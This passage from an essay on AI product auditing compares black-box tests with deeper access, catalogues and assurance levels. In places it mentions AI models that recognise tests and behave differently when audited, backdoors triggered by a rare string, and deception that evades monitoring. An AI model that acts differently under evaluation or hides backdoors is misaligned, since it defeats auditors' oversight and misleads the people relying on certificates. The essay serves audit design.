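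Black-box access also exposes fewer secrets, and the same test still works after the provider replaces the model, as with the retailer's router. But Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice. They contrast AI with human recruiters, who can fake their judgements when an auditor is watching. Software can do this too. Volkswagen's behaved differently during emissions tests, and some AI models now recognise tests. Cen and Alur do list protection against manipulation as future work.

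#### Where the two sides disagree

The two papers disagree less than the title of the first suggests. Casper and colleagues consider queries useful, and Cen and Alur say black-box access isn't enough for every audit. It can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and someone the product has harmed may need to know both. Cen and Alur also cite Casper and colleagues for the point that deeper access can reveal more about how to fix a fault.

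Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues about how much access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur would grant black-box access first and add more where the audit question requires it. They think auditors often don't need the whole training process, because a procedure that must be tailored to each product can't serve thousands of products. Casper and colleagues fear that a black-box default would become permanent and that companies would use it to keep auditors out. They point out that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. They also consider trade secrets a practical problem that secure facilities can solve, while Cen and Alur consider them a reason to limit access.

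Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. If we assume the test messages are a random sample of ordinary mail, the test supports a claim about how often the router fails on such mail. The eight-letter string practically never occurs in ordinary mail, so the measured error rate is correct even though somebody has compromised the router. The test could therefore support a certificate that the router misroutes at most 5 percent of ordinary mail, but not one that nobody can manipulate it.

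#### Whether criticality settles it

Whether a black-box test is enough depends largely on how critical the product is. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should get more access when people want more scrutiny. A backdoor in a retailer's e-mail router would do little damage, and looking for one would probably cost more than it saves. Attackers have more to gain from a backdoor in software that decides which patients a hospital treats first, and it would do more harm there.

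But even when a product's criticality is low, a black-box test isn't enough if a requirement concerns something other than outputs. To certify that the provider trained the router without customers' personal data, someone has to examine the training data.

With general-purpose models, an assessor may also need deeper access to find out how critical the product is. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) point out that the same model can behave very differently across applications. They hope that inspecting its internals will reveal harmful capabilities whatever customers use it for. They describe most black-box evaluation of such models as "asking a machine whether it is safe". This criticism is fair for some chatbot safety tests, but not for a router test, where the tester already knows the right department.

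### What assessment catalogues cover

Assessment catalogues are long, structured lists of questions about a product and its development. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first describes the product and its boundaries, then judges how much harm a failure in each dimension could do.

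Where the harm could be significant, the assessor analyses the risks, sets criteria, and collects the measures the provider has taken against each risk, which can concern the data, the AI component, the software around it, or daily operation. Finally, the assessor looks for conflicts between the dimensions. For example, a provider may need data on applicants' ethnicity to check a CV screener for ethnic bias, but have good reason not to collect it because of data protection.

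In 2022, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the association of TÜV testing companies and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute introduced a certification readiness matrix. It sets the phases of an AI system's life against properties such as robustness and security, and each cell rates how ready that combination is for an audit. The matrix shows assessors where they still lack methods. An excellent product could still get low ratings because nobody yet knows how to check it.

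#### TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue

TÜV AUSTRIA's audit catalogue has three parts: secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional part includes the statistical test on independent samples that Schweighofer and colleagues recommend, so the fuller assessment includes the black-box test.

Besides running benchmark tests, auditors examine the whole development process, from the definition of the task to the user guide. They ask how the developers collected and labelled the data, why they chose this kind of model, and what happens when the product gets an input it can't handle. The security part covers things such as software updates and developer training, and the ethics part begins with whether anyone should build the product.

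Schweighofer and colleagues stress that the scheme is neither accredited nor a conformity assessment under the AI Act. It certifies that a product meets the catalogue's own requirements.

They also list typical mistakes from their audits. In some, developers had

- tested a product only on data from German-speaking countries, although they wanted to sell it throughout Europe,
- used filters to imitate difficult conditions instead of photographing them,
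- put images from the same video into both the training and the test data,
- ignored systematic failures in unusual cases because the overall score was good,
- built a model for a task that a few simple rules could have solved,
- not recorded when the product switched to its backup procedure.

Schweighofer and colleagues don't say how many audits they carried out or how often they found each mistake, so the list can't show which are common.

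A well-known case of leakage involves a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers randomly split 112,120 images from 30,805 patients into training and validation sets. Patients had more than three images each on average, so many ended up in both sets, and the model could recognise the patient instead of the disease. When the developers later kept each patient's images in the same set, the model did worse.

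Mistakes like this one inflate the developer's own test results. A black-box test on fresh cases would reveal most of the consequences, even if no one knew the cause, but it wouldn't reveal the missing records or the unnecessary model. An auditor who relies on the provider's test results, as in many document reviews, has to look for each of these mistakes.

Deeper assessment can also help testers design better black-box tests. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors require providers to define the unusual inputs a product might get, and want test cases for each kind to measure how reliably the product detects them. The maker of a plant-identification app might list photographs of mushrooms, plastic flowers and blurred leaves. A tester can then send the app 300 of each and count how often it confidently names a plant.

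### An attempt to certify an art installation

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) tests the Fraunhofer catalogue on a real product called RIOT, an art installation that shows a film of a riot. A webcam watches the viewer's face, and software called EmoPy estimates whether the viewer feels anger, fear, calm or surprise. The estimated emotion determines how the film continues.

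EmoPy seemed a good candidate because its code is public, several articles describe how the developers built it, and the model has only 15,640 adjustable weights. But nobody had published which trained model the installation used or which emotions it was trained to recognize, so Autischer and colleagues had to make assumptions about both. The development team had moved on to other work years earlier, although the lead developer answered questions.

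They rated four of the six dimensions as medium risk and analysed only two of those four, to keep the work manageable. On reliability, they concluded that the software performed well enough for its purpose and was certifiable with improvements, since documentation and tests of its robustness were incomplete. On fairness, they found no defined groups, no measures and too little analysis of possible bias, and concluded that it was not certifiable without a lot more work. The attempt therefore ended without a positive result, before they had examined the other two medium-risk dimensions.

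This shows only that nobody had documented whether EmoPy is unfair. Since the code is public, a tester could answer that question directly with a black-box test, by collecting photographs of people of different ages and skin colours with known expressions and comparing the error rates. The catalogue was useful because it led the assessors to notice that the question was open.

Autischer and colleagues liked that the catalogue was thorough and clearly separated the model from the software around it, but they found it cumbersome. Some questions were nearly identical, and there was little guidance on how to answer them. The questions are about documents, never code, so an assessor could hardly use the catalogue for a project that consists only of code. They couldn't use TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue instead, because TÜV AUSTRIA hadn't published all of it.

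One attempt on an abandoned art project can't show how well the catalogue works for a company that wants a certificate and has staff to fill the gaps. In a normal certification, the assessors would have sent the developers a list of shortcomings and waited for improvements.

### Assurance levels

An audit doesn't have to be either shallow or complete. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four assurance levels for audits of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models:

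| Level | What auditors get | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Queries to several versions of a system over a few weeks or months, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | At least several months, with some access to internals, samples of training logs, and interviews with staff | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
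| 3 (high) | Several years, with full access to models, training data and safety-related internal communications | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous checks, including hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible, but thought that both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. (Casper is one of the co-authors, and some of the others work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits.)

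Even level 1 goes beyond the test of the retailer's router, since the auditors also see internal information and can switch filters off. Yet Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some fields wouldn't call such limited work an audit. A typical level 1 conclusion would be that the auditors found no evidence of a certain dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. A level 2 auditor could say they had repeated the company's own tests and got the same results.

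The proposal is far too expensive for an e-mail router, but certifiers could copy one part of it at no cost by stating on the certificate what access the assessor had, for example "outputs only, 1,000 messages, no examination of training data". Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods because nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what the auditor could see.

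### What depth costs

#### Time and expertise

Employees who know the retailer's departments can label the e-mails for a router test. A catalogue assessment requires people who understand software, data protection and statistics, and how long it takes depends more on the number of questions than on the size of the product. Autischer and colleagues found the work time-consuming even though their model had only 15,640 weights and they left out two of the dimensions that needed analysis. Searching a large model's internals requires specialists, and their methods are still imperfect, so if they find no dangerous knowledge, they may have looked in the wrong place.

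#### Trade secrets

Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI product. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to protect it during an audit. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or analyse the model through a remote connection that doesn't let them copy it. They could also develop their analysis on a mock model and then have it run on the real one.

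Each of these has drawbacks. An auditor who gets enough information about a model's internal calculations may be able to reconstruct its weights, so the developer has to restrict a remote connection carefully. Tlaie and Farrell prefer visits to the developer's premises but consider them currently unfeasible. They warn that remote access gives spies and hackers another way to steal a model. That is a serious concern for the makers of the most capable models, but a confidentiality agreement is usually enough for a router provider.

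#### Paperwork that proves little

Autischer and colleagues suggest that documents alone might be enough for a certificate under the Fraunhofer catalogue. They see this as an advantage for providers with secrets to protect, but it is also the catalogue's greatest weakness. What people wrote down may not be what they did, and neither determines how the product behaves. A provider with good technical writers could do well on the catalogue with a mediocre product.

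An auditor can reduce the problem by repeating a random sample of the provider's own tests, as Brundage and colleagues propose for level 2. Suppose the provider of a CV screener submits reports on 40 bias tests and has embellished ten of the reports. An auditor who repeats five of the tests, chosen at random, has a 78 percent chance of picking at least one with an embellished report. This takes an eighth of the work of repeating them all, and a provider that expects such checks has good reason to report honestly.

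### Findings that should lead to a deeper assessment

When a product's errors do little harm and can be measured, it makes sense to start with a black-box test and look deeper only if there is a reason to. A failed test isn't always a reason. If the router misroutes 9 percent of messages, it isn't good enough, and it is the provider's job to find out why.

A passed test can still be a reason to investigate further. Suppose the router makes 35 errors in 1,000 messages, few enough to meet the 5 percent limit, but its provider reports an error rate of 2 percent. If the true rate were 2 percent, a tester would see 35 or more errors in only about one test in 750, so the provider's figure is almost certainly wrong for this retailer's mail. The provider may have tested on messages from the training data, or on another shop's much easier mail. If the certifier relies on the provider's figures for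 anything else, such as updates between full tests, it should find out why the two rates differ.

Other findings call for different kinds of access:

| Finding | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| The product does much better in the test than in normal service | Which version ran each time, and whether the software can recognise a test |
| Errors cluster in one language or group of people | The training examples and labels for that group |
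| A trivial change, such as an extra space, changes many answers | The model's scores or weights, to search systematically for inputs that cause errors |
| The product makes a serious error that nobody can explain | Explanation tools first, then the training data and the model's internals |
| The product gives different answers from last month, but the provider reports no update | Version records, and who can approve a change |
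| A buyer wants to use the product for more critical decisions | The risk analysis for the new use, and everything the law then requires |

The certifier should write such a list into the contract before the test. Otherwise a provider can object that it agreed only to a black-box test, and the certifier may hesitate to delay a certificate the client has paid for. It also helps to agree on how much access the certifier will get. For example, if errors cluster in English messages, the certifier needs to see the English training examples, not the provider's entire source code.

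The provider may still refuse. A refusal doesn't prove that anything is wrong, since the provider may have promised to keep its other customers' data confidential. But the certifier presumes non-compliance until the evidence shows otherwise, so it can't issue the certificate if the open question affects the requirement.
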